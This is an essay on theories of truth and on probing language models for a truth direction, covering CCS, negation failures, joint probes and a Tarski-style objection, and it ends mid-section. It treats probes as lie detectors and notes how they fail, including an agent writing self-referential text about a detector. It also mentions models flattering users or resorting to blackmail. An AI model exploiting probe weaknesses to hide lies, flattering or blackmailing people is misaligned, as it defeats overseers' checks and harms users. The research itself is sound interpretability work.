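This argument looks valid: "Torture is wrong. The United States tortured prisoners at Abu Ghraib. So the United States did something wrong." On the usual account, an argument is valid if the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion. But one premise here is moral and the other is historical. In 1997 Tappolet asked what kind of truth applies to all three sentences and, if there is one, why we need any other. According to *Validity for Strong Pluralists* (Cotnoir 2013), pluralists can deny that mixed arguments like this one are ever valid, accept a general truth property, or give up the usual account of validity.

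Beall (2000), in *On Mixed Inferences and Pluralism about Truth Predicates*, suggested that pluralists copy many-valued logic. Logicians who use several values call some of them "designated", and count an argument as valid if its conclusion must have a designated value whenever all its premises do. In the example about heat and manslaughter, 2 and 1 would be designated and 0 would not. A valid argument could then have premises with the values 2 and 1 and a conclusion with the value 1. Tappolet replied that all these sentences share the feature of being designated, and that it is hard to believe this isn't a kind of truth.

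She also argued that the rules of logic are the same for every kind of truth. We may infer "p or q" from "p" whatever p is about, so only the general kind of truth seems to matter to reasoning. Cotnoir replies that the kinds may still support different inferences outside pure logic. For example, if moral truths can't be hidden from everyone, we can infer from a moral claim's truth that someone could know it, but the same inference may fail for historical claims.

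Cotnoir then tries to define validity without any single property that valid arguments preserve. Each sentence gets a list of 1s and 0s, with one place for each subject. If the only subjects are morals and history, a true moral claim gets (1, 0) and a true historical claim gets (0, 1). A conjunction has a 1 only where both its conjuncts do. An argument is valid if, on every permitted assignment of lists, its conclusion has a 1 wherever the conjunction of its premises has a 1. Cotnoir proves that this definition yields exactly classical propositional logic.

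True mixed conjunctions are a problem for this approach. Combining (1, 0) with (0, 1) gives (0, 0), as if the conjunction were false in every way. Two such premises don't entail everything, because validity depends on every assignment, and some other assignments give both premises the same list. But the true conjunction still has no truth property. Strollo (2018) argues in *Algebraic Semantics and Mixed Validities. A Reply to Cotnoir* that the approach is untenable.

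Wright sees no independent reason why validity must preserve a single substantial property. He argues that people care about valid arguments because true premises lead to true conclusions, and for that it is enough that the conclusion falls under the concept of truth whenever the premises do. He doesn't object to calling "falling under the concept of truth" a property.

Strollo (2024), in *Strong Alethic Pluralism and the Fragmentation of Logical Validity*, finds a problem that remains even if no single argument mixes subjects. Suppose a valid argument in chemistry preserves correspondence and a valid argument in ethics preserves coherence. The two arguments then seem to be valid in different senses, which would mean that logicians have been studying many kinds of validity when they thought there was only one. On this view, a shared concept of truth doesn't help, because a concept can group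 things that have nothing important in common.

One remedy Strollo considers is to turn every argument into a single sentence of the form "if the premises, then the conclusion". Such sentences are compounds, so if compounds have their own truth property, an argument's validity can always be defined as its sentence necessarily having that property. Another remedy is to return to designation. Strollo argues that designation isn't general truth under another name, because in some many-valued logics whether a compound is designated doesn't depend only on which of its parts are designated, whereas the truth of a compound arguably must depend only on which of its parts are true.

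The argument from validity shows that pluralists need some description that fits every truth, but not that this description must pick out a substantial nature. Logic already leaves out nearly everything about the sentences it deals with, and it is unclear why it would need truths to have more in common than being "true in one way or another".

### What "everything Chen said is true" says

Suppose Chen has talked about the weather, set theory and whether people should keep their promises. Someone who missed the conversation but trusts Chen can still say "everything Chen said is true". This speaker doesn't know which subjects came up, so they can't be choosing a kind of truth to suit each one. If "true" had a separate meaning for each subject, it would be hard to say which meaning the speaker was using.

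The obvious answer for pluralists who accept one concept of truth is that each of Chen's remarks falls under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia offers the paraphrase "true in one way or another", and notes that this may commit pluralists to a disjunctive property, that of having at least one of the particular truth properties. Another question is in what way the generalisation itself is true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pluralists can treat it like a long conjunction, which is true if each of Chen's remarks is true in its own way.

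The argument works against anyone who thinks "true" changes meaning from one subject to another. It has little force against the view that a single concept of truth covers several properties, because the deflationists' schema is enough to explain how people can endorse remarks they didn't hear. Gamester points out that even philosophers who think nothing is true have explained how the word could be useful for endorsing what others say, for instance by treating talk of truth as a pretence. If people can use "true" to generalise even when it picks out no property, that use can't prove that all truths have a property in common.

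### One standard or several

A belief is correct if and only if it is true. This seems to hold equally for beliefs about fashion and physics, and the same standard seems to apply to assertions. Under strong pluralism, though, a belief about triangles is correct when it has the truth property for trigonometry, and a belief about antibodies is correct when it has the truth property for immunology. Lynch objects that this replaces one standard with many. He also argues against the view that "true" has several meanings, saying it would be remarkable if all of them happened to describe something worth aiming at.

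Wright can explain why this is no coincidence. He tests whether a property is a truth property by checking it against platitudes, some of which are about correct belief, so a property that set no standard for belief would fail this test.

Even if different properties make beliefs true in different subjects, there could still be one standard for belief. "Keep to the speed limit" is one rule, although it requires different speeds on different roads. "A belief is correct if and only if it is true" could likewise be one rule, although what it requires varies by subject. Stating this rule takes a general concept that applies across subjects, which the concept of truth provides.

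In addition to a general word, Lynch's supporters may want a general property that explains why all the particular ones are worth aiming at. Pluralists can offer the disjunctive property and say that a belief is correct if and only if it is true in the first way, or the second, or any of the others. But this property does little to explain why anyone should want beliefs that are true in any of these ways, and the Internet Encyclopedia reports the worry that it isn't robust enough to serve as a standard.

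Michael Dummett's comparison of truth with winning makes this worry more pressing. Chess players win by checkmate and football teams by scoring more goals, but in both cases the aim is to win. Edwards has built a theory on this comparison, in which truth is a single property that statements acquire in different ways. A chess player wins because of checkmate, but tries for checkmate because it wins the game. If truth is like winning, correspondence or coherence may explain why a particular statement is true, while truth in general explains why correspondence and coherence matter, which a mere list of them would not explain.

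This is the best argument for a shared property, but it assumes that truth sets a standard everywhere. Ferrari and Moruzzi reject that assumption in *Ecumenical Alethic Pluralism* and defend a pluralism in which truth sets no robust standard in matters of taste but does in other subjects. Even if they are wrong about taste, a strong pluralist could deny that the standards in different subjects need a common explanation. People may care about getting chemistry right and getting ethics right for different reasons.

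### Building a general truth from the particular ones

The last argument needs no premises about logic, language or belief. Suppose there are several truth properties, F₁ to Fₙ, and no others. We can then define a universal one, F_U:

for every p, p is F_U if and only if p is F₁ or … or Fₙ

Every truth has F_U and nothing else does, so strong pluralism's list of truth properties seems to supply the shared property that the view denies. Philosophers call this the instability challenge because stating the view seems to undermine it.

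F_U is more of a threat to pluralism about truth than some other properties that all truths share, because all and only truths have it, and they have it because of the ways in which they are true. Being a sentence, for example, is a property that all true sentences share, but it poses no problem because false sentences have it too.

Whether F_U exists depends on what properties are. On an abundant view, the members of any collection, however mixed, share a property, even if it is only the property of belonging to that collection, so F_U exists. On a sparse view, things share a property only if they are alike in some respect. All even numbers are alike in being divisible by two, but a claim that corresponds to the facts and one that coheres with a body of law may be alike only in that each has some property on the list. If truth properties must be sparse, a strong pluralist can deny that F_U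 is one of them.

*Stabilizing alethic pluralism* (Pedersen 2010) uses this distinction to defend pluralism, and adds a reply that works even if F_U exists. The reply is that a statement is F_U because it has one of the properties F₁ to Fₙ, not the other way round, so those properties are more basic than F_U. Anyone who accepts this is a moderate pluralist, but the particular properties still explain why a statement is F_U.

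If we grant the abundant view, the instability argument refutes strong pluralism as literally stated but does little damage to the idea behind it. The same method gives all jade the property of being jadeite or nephrite, but that doesn't show that jade is one mineral. Likewise, a disjunctive property such as F_U can't give a monist the single underlying nature they want truth to have. F_U is enough for valid arguments and for generalisations about what Chen said. Only the demand for a property that explains why truth matters seems to require more.

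Ferrari, Moruzzi and Pedersen (2021), in *Austere Truth Pluralism*, argue that strong pluralism, which rejects a shared property like F_U, is better because it assumes less. That advantage is modest if F_U is nothing over and above the properties we use to define it.

A more serious reason is the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". By the schema, L is true if and only if L is not true, which is a contradiction. Gamester examines Cotnoir's suggestion that strong pluralists have their own solution. Take the sentence "This sentence is not T₁", where T₁ is one truth property, and suppose that sentences of its kind can be true only by having another, T₂. Then it is T₂ if and only if it is not T₁, which is not a contradiction. A general truth property would rule out this solution, because a sentence stating that it lacks that property would have no other way to be true.

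The solution requires infinitely many truth properties, because a sentence that says it has neither T₁ nor T₂ needs a third, a sentence that says it has none of those three needs a fourth, and so on. Pluralists who divide truth by subject usually accept only a few. Gamester adds that all these paradoxical sentences seem to have the same subject, truth, so dividing truth by subject wouldn't separate them. He thinks pluralists who divide truth by logical form are better placed, since there is no limit to how complex a sentence can be, but he doesn't claim to have fully defended their solution. They would also have to forbid infinitely long disjunctions, because "T₁ or T₂ or …" would define F_U again and bring back the paradox.

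## What a single truth direction would have to be

A probe can succeed by detecting something other than truth, so researchers need a standard for deciding which patterns in a model's activations represent truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets all four, the more sense it makes to treat it as a belief.

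### Four requirements

Accuracy requires a probe to be mostly right on questions that the model should get right. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but makes no such assumption about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable, because a model trained on misleading text could reasonably believe false things. But reasonableness is harder to test than truth, and it explains less about why a model performs well.

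Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because the probe may be detecting another property that coincides with truth on the test list. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that classified common facts well, but their lists contained sentences such as "penguins can fly" and no negations such as "penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to one list of common facts and found that the probes did not detect truth in general. Accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

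Coherence requires the probe to label related sentences consistently. A sentence and its negation should get opposite labels, while "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same one. A probe that works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work when "and" joins them. Coherence need not be perfect. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact probabilistic coherence in models' representations, and treats the departures as something to measure rather than a reason to abandon the idea.

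Researchers can test whether a probe is coherent without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is either even or odd, so a coherent probe should not classify both claims as true or both as false. Collin Burns and colleagues based a method of training probes on this idea. But a set of false claims can also be coherent. Everything that would be true if Napoleon had won at Waterloo fits together, so a perfectly coherent probe could track what would be true in that case instead of what is actually true.

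Use requires the representation to guide the model's behaviour the way beliefs guide action. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. If researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model switches to the newspaper, that would be evidence that it was relying on the representation. A probe's success isn't evidence of this, because information that is easy to read may have no effect on what a system does, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*.

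Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". The effect of a belief depends on the model's goal, since accurate beliefs help a model both to inform and to mislead, but it writes opposite things in each case. Use alone is also not enough to identify a truth direction, because a model may rely on how familiar a claim sounds or on what the user wants to hear, and changing its representation of either would also change its answers.

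Some evidence suggests that models act on beliefs, but it doesn't show where in the model those beliefs are. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from their responses to different prompts about kidney disease screening, the bluffing game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Attributing beliefs to highly capable models was useful for predicting what they did in these settings. It would be useful whether one internal signal carried the beliefs or a hundred did.

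Uniformity requires the same representation of truth, and the same way of decoding it, in every domain. A probe trained on statements about cities would then also work on statements about job candidates. A model that stored truth along one dimension but reversed the sign for some subjects would fail this requirement, because Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two ways of decoding. Uniformity isn't enough to identify truth, since "most people would agree with this" might also have one direction that works for every subject.

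Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity pragmatic because it benefits the people reading the model. In the most uniform case, one direction at one layer marks truth for every sentence. In the least uniform, no direction works even within a narrow domain. They expect real models to fall somewhere between, depending partly on the tools available. For example, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that probes for logically complex sentences work better at later layers, perhaps because the model computes the truth of a sentence's parts before the truth of the whole. If someone could predict the right layer from a sentence's structure, one method would work for all of them, and Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as high uniformity. Better tools can therefore make a model more uniform in their sense, even if the model itself stays the same.

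A representation can do well on some of the four requirements and badly on others. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to models' internal representations of emotion. There is strong evidence that models use these representations, because altering them changes how often models flatter users or resort to blackmail, but nobody has yet established that the representations are uniform.

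### What theories of truth leave open

Truth monism does not imply that a model has a single truth direction. Even if every true statement is true by corresponding to the facts, a model might finish recalling facts about cities and calculating sums at different layers, and leave the results in unrelated places. Similarly, being even is a single property, but people check a long numeral by looking at its last digit and a handful of coins by pairing them up, and the two checks needn't share a step.

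Strong pluralism is equally compatible with a single direction. A model might check legal claims against memorized statutes and sums against the rules of arithmetic, then record both results in the same way because it uses them only to determine whether to assert the sentence. Similarly, a school can mark wins at chess and football with the same tick on its noticeboard, although winning consists in very different things in the two games.

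Deflationism allows for a truth direction, but it gives a good reason not to assume that a model marks every belief as true. If calling a sentence true is just another way of making the statement, as deflationists hold, a model can use what it knows without ever classifying sentences as true. To recommend an umbrella, it has to represent that umbrellas keep people dry, but it doesn't have to represent the sentence "umbrellas keep people dry." However, a model that has to grade an essay or decide whether to repeat a user's claim does have to sort true sentences from false ones, and deflationists have no reason to deny that it could use an internal mark to do so.

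Theories of truth therefore don't predict how many truth directions a model will have, but the arguments about them suggest useful tests. Monists pointed to several jobs that a general notion of truth does, and researchers can check whether a candidate direction does the same jobs inside a model.

### Tests from the philosophical arguments

Researchers could turn the problem of mixed conjunctions into a test by training a probe on simple moral and arithmetical sentences and then applying it to sentences such as "killing innocent people is wrong and 7 + 5 = 12". They would need some conjunctions with both halves true, some with only the moral half true, some with only the arithmetical half true, and some with neither half true. A general mark of truth should separate the conjunctions with two true halves from the rest.

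A high AUROC would not be enough to pass. The activation for a conjunction might contain a separate signal for whether each half is true, and a probe that added these signals would give high scores when both halves were true, middling scores when one was, and low scores when neither was. It would rank the conjunctions well even if the model had never computed whether any of them was true as a whole. Replacing "and" with "or" would test for this. "Killing innocent people is wrong or 7 + 5 = 13" is true, and the same sentence with "and" is false, but a probe that only adds the two signals gives both the same score.

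A longer version of the test could use a generalisation. The model reads a list of true claims about the weather, set theory and promises, followed by "everything on this list is true". Changing any one claim from true to false should change the model's verdict on the last sentence, whatever the claim's domain.

Mixed arguments test whether the verdict in one domain affects the verdict in another. One example is "Breaking a promise is wrong. Ada broke a promise on Tuesday. So Ada did something wrong on Tuesday." Ada is invented, so the model has no information about her beyond the text. If researchers pushed the activation for the premise about Tuesday towards falsity, the score for the moral conclusion should fall to somewhere in the middle, since Ada may have done something else wrong that day. Doing the same to an irrelevant premise, such as "Ada owns a bicycle", should not change the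 score.

A model could pass this test without a single truth direction if it had separate marks for facts and morals and learned connections between them, just as pluralists can accept mixed arguments as valid. To find out whether the marks are the same, researchers would have to push the factual premise along the direction found for *moral* sentences. If the conclusion still responds correctly, the two domains probably share something.

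The argument that truth is one standard for all beliefs suggests a way to test whether a model uses a direction as that standard. If a single direction sets the standard for what a model asserts, then pushing activations along a direction found with chemistry should also change what the model asserts about tax law. In an experiment that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, altered its activations along a candidate direction, and measured how likely it was to answer "True" or "False". A direction could pass their test by controlling only the choice between those two words. The umbrella question is better here because a good answer to it contains neither word.

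Ying and colleagues define truth directions by what they encode and leave open whether the definition should also require an effect on behaviour. This is a reasonable way to study encoding, but a truth direction in their sense might have no effect on behaviour and so fail the test of use.

### What a joint probe can hide

A joint probe is trained on examples from many domains at once. It may do well on all of them without having found something they share. Ying and colleagues take such success as confirming that domain-general directions exist, but that inference is risky if "domain-general" means more than "works on every domain in the training set", as a small example shows.

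Imagine two models whose activations have only four dimensions. For each domain, let d be the shift from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. Activations for individual statements vary randomly around these averages, with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension.

In the overlapping model, the shift for domain A is (1, 2, 0, 0) and the shift for domain B is (1, 0, 2, 0). Both domains use the first dimension, and each also uses one that the other doesn't. In the separate model, the shifts are (0, √5, 0, 0) for A and (0, 0, √5, 0) for B, so the domains share no dimension. All four shifts have length √5, which makes truth equally easy to find in each domain.

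For a probe with weights w, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, measured in units of the noise, is

separation = w·d / |w|

where |w| is the length of w. Within a domain,

AUROC = Φ(separation / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 is there because AUROC compares two statements, each with its own noise.

A simple probe uses the shift as its weights. When trained on A, it has a separation of √5, or about 2.24, on new statements from A, which gives an AUROC of 0.94 in both models. In the overlapping model, its separation on B is 1/√5, so its AUROC there is only 0.62. The cosine similarity between the two shifts, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is 0.2 in this model. In the separate model, the cosine similarity and the separation on B are both 0, so the probe does no better than chance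 on B.

A joint probe trained on equal numbers of statements from A and B has weights that point along A + B. In the overlapping model, this sum is (2, 2, 2, 0), and the separation on either domain is 6/√12, or about 1.73. In the separate model, the sum is (0, √5, √5, 0), and the separation on either domain is 5/√10, or about 1.58.

| Probe | Tested on | AUROC, overlapping model | AUROC, separate model |
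|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | A | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Trained on A | B | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Trained on A and B | A or B | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Trained on A and B | C, a new domain | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The joint probe does almost as well in the separate model, where A and B have no shared dimension to find. It succeeds by adding the dimension that A uses to the one that B uses. For a statement from A, B's dimension contributes only noise, which lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.87.

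Directions like this are easy to find. Some set of weights will give a positive separation in every domain unless a mixture of the shifts cancels to zero, as it would if B's shift were the exact opposite of A's. A handful of shifts in a space of 8,192 dimensions is unlikely to cancel. A joint probe's success rules out such a reversal, but researchers learn little about a model from that. The probe's score will fall as researchers add domains that share nothing, and with ten domains in the separate model it would be 0.69. The score falls less far if truth is easier to find in each domain. With shifts of length 5, a joint probe for five wholly separate domains would still score 0.94.

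The two models can be distinguished by testing the joint probe on a domain it was not trained on. Let the shift for a new domain C be (1, 0, 0, 2) in the overlapping model and (0, 0, 0, √5) in the separate one. The joint probe scores 0.66 on C in the overlapping model, because C also uses the first dimension, and 0.50, which is chance, in the separate model. Training on more domains would widen this gap. With ten training domains, the joint probe would still be at chance on a new domain in the separate model, but it would score 0.72 in a larger version of the overlapping model, because the shared dimension would have more weight relative to the dimensions specific to single domains.

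Even in the overlapping model, the joint probe differs from the shared direction. A probe that used only the first dimension would score 0.76 on each of A, B and C. The joint probe scores higher than that on the domains it was trained on and lower on the new one. Researchers who choose the probe with the best average score on familiar domains may therefore reject one that would work better on unfamiliar domains.

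In the separate model, the joint probe is a geometric counterpart of disjunctive truth. Every moral or arithmetical truth has the property of being true in the moral way or the arithmetical way, but that property doesn't help explain what makes a legal claim true. Training a joint probe on any list of domains can usually produce a general direction, just as the instability argument can produce a general truth property from any list of particular ones. In the overlapping model, true statements are alike in some respect, as philosophers with a sparse view of properties require. Until a joint probe has succeeded on domains left out of its training, its success may come only from adding separate signals together.

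Poor transfer is also ambiguous. Domains A and B have something in common, even though the transfer score from A to B is only 0.62. Ying and colleagues rightly warn against inferring from such a score that two domains share nothing.

A new domain is not a perfect test. The shared dimension might track whether most people accept a sentence rather than whether it is true, and it would still work on any new domain made up of settled facts. A score of 0.50 on C might also mean only that C is unusual, so it is better to hold out each domain in turn than to rely on one.

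Measuring AUROC within each domain can also hide a failure of uniformity. Suppose that every statement in B, true or false, has an activation 3 units higher on the second dimension of the overlapping model. The joint probe's AUROC on B is still 0.89, because all of B's scores rise by the same amount. With the weights scaled to length 1, that amount is about 1.73, which equals the gap between the average true and false scores. The average false statement from B therefore gets the same score as the average true statement from A, so no single cut-off can work for both domains.

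### Does Tarski's theorem rule out a truth probe?

A more sweeping objection is that no probe could capture truth, however many domains it trained on. In the July 2026 blog post *Truth is not a direction*, Abel Jansma, a complex systems researcher at the University of Amsterdam, bases this objection on a theorem by the Polish logician Alfred Tarski.

The theorem grew out of the liar paradox, which Tarski, in *Truth and Proof*, describes as a basic obstacle to defining truth in natural languages. It relies on diagonalisation. In a language that can describe its own sentences, for any property the language can express, there is a sentence that is true exactly when it has that property. If the property is "is not true", that sentence is the liar sentence. A consistent formal language of this kind therefore can't contain a truth predicate that obeys the schema for all its own sentences.

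Jansma applies the same technique to a probe, using the sentence "the probe marks this sentence as false". If the probe marks it as true, the sentence is false, and if the probe marks it as false, the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong either way. English can describe probes and their outputs, so there is such a sentence for any probe.

This paradox, as Jansma calls it, is milder than the liar. A probe is a fixed computation, so anyone can run it, look at the verdict and conclude that the opposite is correct. Weaver (2025), in *Truth and meaningfulness*, considers a similar sentence about a function that assigns every meaningful sentence its actual truth value. That sentence leads to a contradiction, and Weaver infers that we can't assume every meaningful sentence has a definite truth value. A probe is only an attempt at such a function, and the argument proves that the attempt fails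 on at least one sentence.

The argument also works equally well against nonlinear classifiers, as Jansma acknowledges, so it has little to do with directions. It would even work against the answer key in the back of a textbook if someone added the sentence "the answer key marks this sentence as false". It also doesn't favour many directions over one, because joining the truth predicates of separate domains with "or" brings back the liar paradox, as Cotnoir shows in *Pluralism and Paradox*. A system with a separate probe for each domain and a rule for choosing between them has the same problem, because it can't correctly label the sentence "this system marks this sentence as false".

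Jansma tried the argument on a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. He trained a probe on 120 labelled sentences and tested it on 36 others, with 94% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.98. It also scored "this sentence is written in English" correctly, so self-reference alone did not confuse it. On sentences about the probe's own verdict, its scores varied widely. The theorem doesn't predict this scatter. It guarantees only that the probe will be wrong about such sentences, and a probe that confidently marked them all as true would be just as wrong. The scatter probably reflects how unlike the training sentences they were. The probe's only errors among the 36 were on arithmetic sentences, such as "five times seven is thirty-five", and this result is more relevant to whether truth has one direction.

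A probe that gave scores between 0 and 1 instead of two verdicts would still fail on some paradoxical sentences. Suppose that denying a sentence with score x produces one with score 1 − x. A sentence that denies its own truth then needs a score for which x = 1 − x, and ½ works. But no score works for "this sentence scores below ½". Any score below ½ makes it plainly true, so its score should be 1, while any score of ½ or more makes it plainly false, so its score should be 0. One could ban sentences with such sharp cutoffs, but English contains them. In any case, as Jansma notes, an ordinary probe doesn't work this way merely because its outputs lie between 0 and 1. A score of ½ usually means that the classifier is uncertain, and few people would take it to mean that the sentence is half true.

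None of this affects a probe for ordinary statements. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025), which derives Tarski's result from a more general theorem, notes that the result does not exclude a truth predicate for a restricted language, or a partial one that need not obey every instance of the schema. Claims about cities, tax law and chemistry don't mention the probe, and the argument leaves open whether a probe could be right about all of them. Someone could in principle write the troublesome sentence as pure arithmetic by translating the model's entire computation into a statement about numbers, but that statement would have to describe billions of weights, so it would be easy to tell from ordinary arithmetic. A more realistic case is an AI agent that writes "the lie detector will flag this message", which engineers can check by looking at the detector's output.

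Jansma does not think the argument makes probes useless, and compares it with the undecidable problems of mathematics, which have not seriously hindered mathematicians. The argument also matters little for detecting lies because a lie detector has to report what the model takes to be true, and the model can be wrong. Suppose the model takes "the probe marks this sentence as false" to be false, and the probe therefore marks it as false. The sentence is then true, so the model is mistaken, but the probe has still correctly reported what the model takes to be false.

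## Evidence for a general truth direction

Most of the evidence for a general truth direction dates from 2022 to 2024 and comes from models much weaker than today's. Most progress came when researchers trained a probe that seemed to detect truth, others found simple sentences that it got wrong, and the explanation for those errors led to a better probe.

### Finding truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read a model's knowledge without telling the probe which statements were true. They used the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be right answers to a clear question. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model one text with the answer "Yes" and another with "No", and recorded an activation for each. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation,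 and did the same for "No", to hide the most obvious difference between the two texts, the answer word.

They then trained a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the answer in the text is right. Call this p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search or CCS, adjusts the probe to minimise

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the questions.

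The term on the left is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, which is also true of a useless probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5. The term on the right is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0, so it penalizes that probe. The method still needs the term on the left, because a probe that gave every text 0 would make the term on the right zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a probe that gives 0.5 to both texts and 1 for a probe that gives 0 to both.

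The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "right", so a probe with the ends swapped could do equally well. Burns and colleagues scored their probes both ways and reported the better result, which means CCS's reported accuracy can't be below 50%.

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. On average over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the model rated more probable, after correcting for bias towards one answer, was right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also transferred well. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews, where the question is whether the review is positive, averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that models may represent truth in the same way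 across tasks.

In another test, they put wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the wrong answers, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model. The result is therefore only tentative evidence of the gap between knowledge and output that a lie detector would exploit. They did not test deliberate lies because they knew of no suitable test at the time. Of their models, only GPT-J was of the type behind today's chatbots, and the accuracy of CCS on it was just 61.7%.

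### What else fits the rule

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on a larger model of that type, LLaMA 30b. They used plain sentences and their negations, such as "the earth orbits the sun" and "the earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes had very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%.

Most of these probes had learned to detect the word "not". At the model's last layer, their average probability was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, although only about half of each kind were true. Such a probe satisfies the loss almost perfectly, because exactly one sentence in each pair contains a negation. Subtracting the averages was supposed to hide this difference. It may have failed because these probes were small neural networks, which can find differences that remain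 when two groups have the same average.

CCS assumes that, once the difference in wording is removed, the most prominent remaining difference between the paired texts is that one is true and the other false. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that some other difference may be more prominent.

Better preprocessing might deal with "not", but other properties are harder to exclude. Levinstein and Herrmann list one such property, being believed by most Westerners. If most Westerners wrongly believed that a certain medicine was safe, a probe that tracked their opinion would give "the medicine is safe" a probability near 1 and "the medicine is not safe" a probability near 0, so its loss would be close to zero. A probe that tracked the truth would give the opposite answers and have the same loss.

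Levinstein and Herrmann support this by pointing out that, for any property, the probability that a sentence has it and the probability that it lacks it sum to 1. This doesn't quite show that CCS would accept every property, because CCS compares a sentence with its negation. Most Westerners probably have no opinion on the atomic number of scandium, so they believe neither that it is 21 nor that it isn't. A probe that tracked majority opinion would give both claims a probability near 0, and the loss would penalise it heavily. But when most people have an opinion on a question, the loss can't distinguish that opinion from truth.

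### The failure on negated sentences

Labels rule out some of these rivals, since a probe that only detected "not" would do badly on a labelled list. But the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained with labels still did badly on negated statements. They were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of those facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

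Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explained this by suggesting that a model may represent how closely two things are associated, as Beijing is with China. In affirmative sentences like "Beijing is in China", close association goes with truth. "Beijing is not in China" involves the same association but is false. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could be detecting either property, and if it detects association, it will get the negations wrong.

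Including each statement's opposite in the training data keeps association from predicting truth. Marks and Tegmark paired sentences about cities with their negations, and comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" with their "smaller than" counterparts.

They also recommended the difference-of-means probe, a simple probe whose weights are the average true activation minus the average false one. The more common method, logistic regression, adjusts the weights to separate the training examples as cleanly as possible. If the direction for another property, such as topic, overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression may tilt the weights to reduce interference from that property. The tilted direction can separate the training examples better but match the model's truth direction less closely.

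With these changes, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on claims about what Spanish words mean, in LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The two subjects have little in common, so this is fairly good evidence that the probes detected something general.

Probes that seem to detect truth could instead be detecting how predictable the text is. The model assigns much higher probability to true claims about Spanish words than to false ones, and the correlation between truth and log probability is 0.95. For negated claims, the correlation is −0.89, because the most likely way to continue "the Spanish word 'carne' does not mean" is with the word's actual meaning, which makes the claim false. Marks and Tegmark trained a separate probe on text that was neither true nor false but had likely or unlikely endings. It did worse than chance on datasets where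 truth and probability are negatively correlated, so predictability can't explain the truth probes' success on those datasets.

### Making a model treat false sentences as true

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions affect what a model writes. They gave the model two claims about Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and a third claim with no label. They added a candidate direction to the activations at the end of the third claim, using just enough that the probe would score an average false statement like an average true one. Then they compared the probabilities that the next word would be "TRUE" or "FALSE".

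Let v be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many claims. The effect of the change on false claims is

effect = (v_altered − v_false) / (v_true − v_false)

where v_true and v_false are the values without any alteration. If v were normally −0.6 for false claims and 0.6 for true ones, and the change raised the value for false claims to 0.42, the effect would be 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means that the change did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false claims as TRUE as confidently as it labels real truths.

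In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the difference-of-means direction from sentences about cities and their negations to false Spanish claims had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true ones had an opposite effect of 0.97. A logistic regression probe trained on the same sentences classified Spanish claims about as accurately, but its effects were only 0.33 and 0.52. So a probe can classify sentences well even if its direction has relatively little influence on the model's answers. The contrast was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the effects were 0.81 and 0.95 for difference of means and 0.61 and 1.00 for logistic regression.

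These experiments go beyond classification, since a direction found with cities changed the model's verdicts about Spanish. But the direction for likely and unlikely text, found in the same way, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model, even though it was a poor guide to truth. This makes the experiments harder to interpret. Marks and Tegmark suggest it happened because truth and probability almost coincide for the Spanish claims. So a change that moves the model's verdict from FALSE to TRUE may work by making the claim seem more likely. Repeating the experiment on negated Spanish claims would be a better test.

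### A direction that flips with "not"

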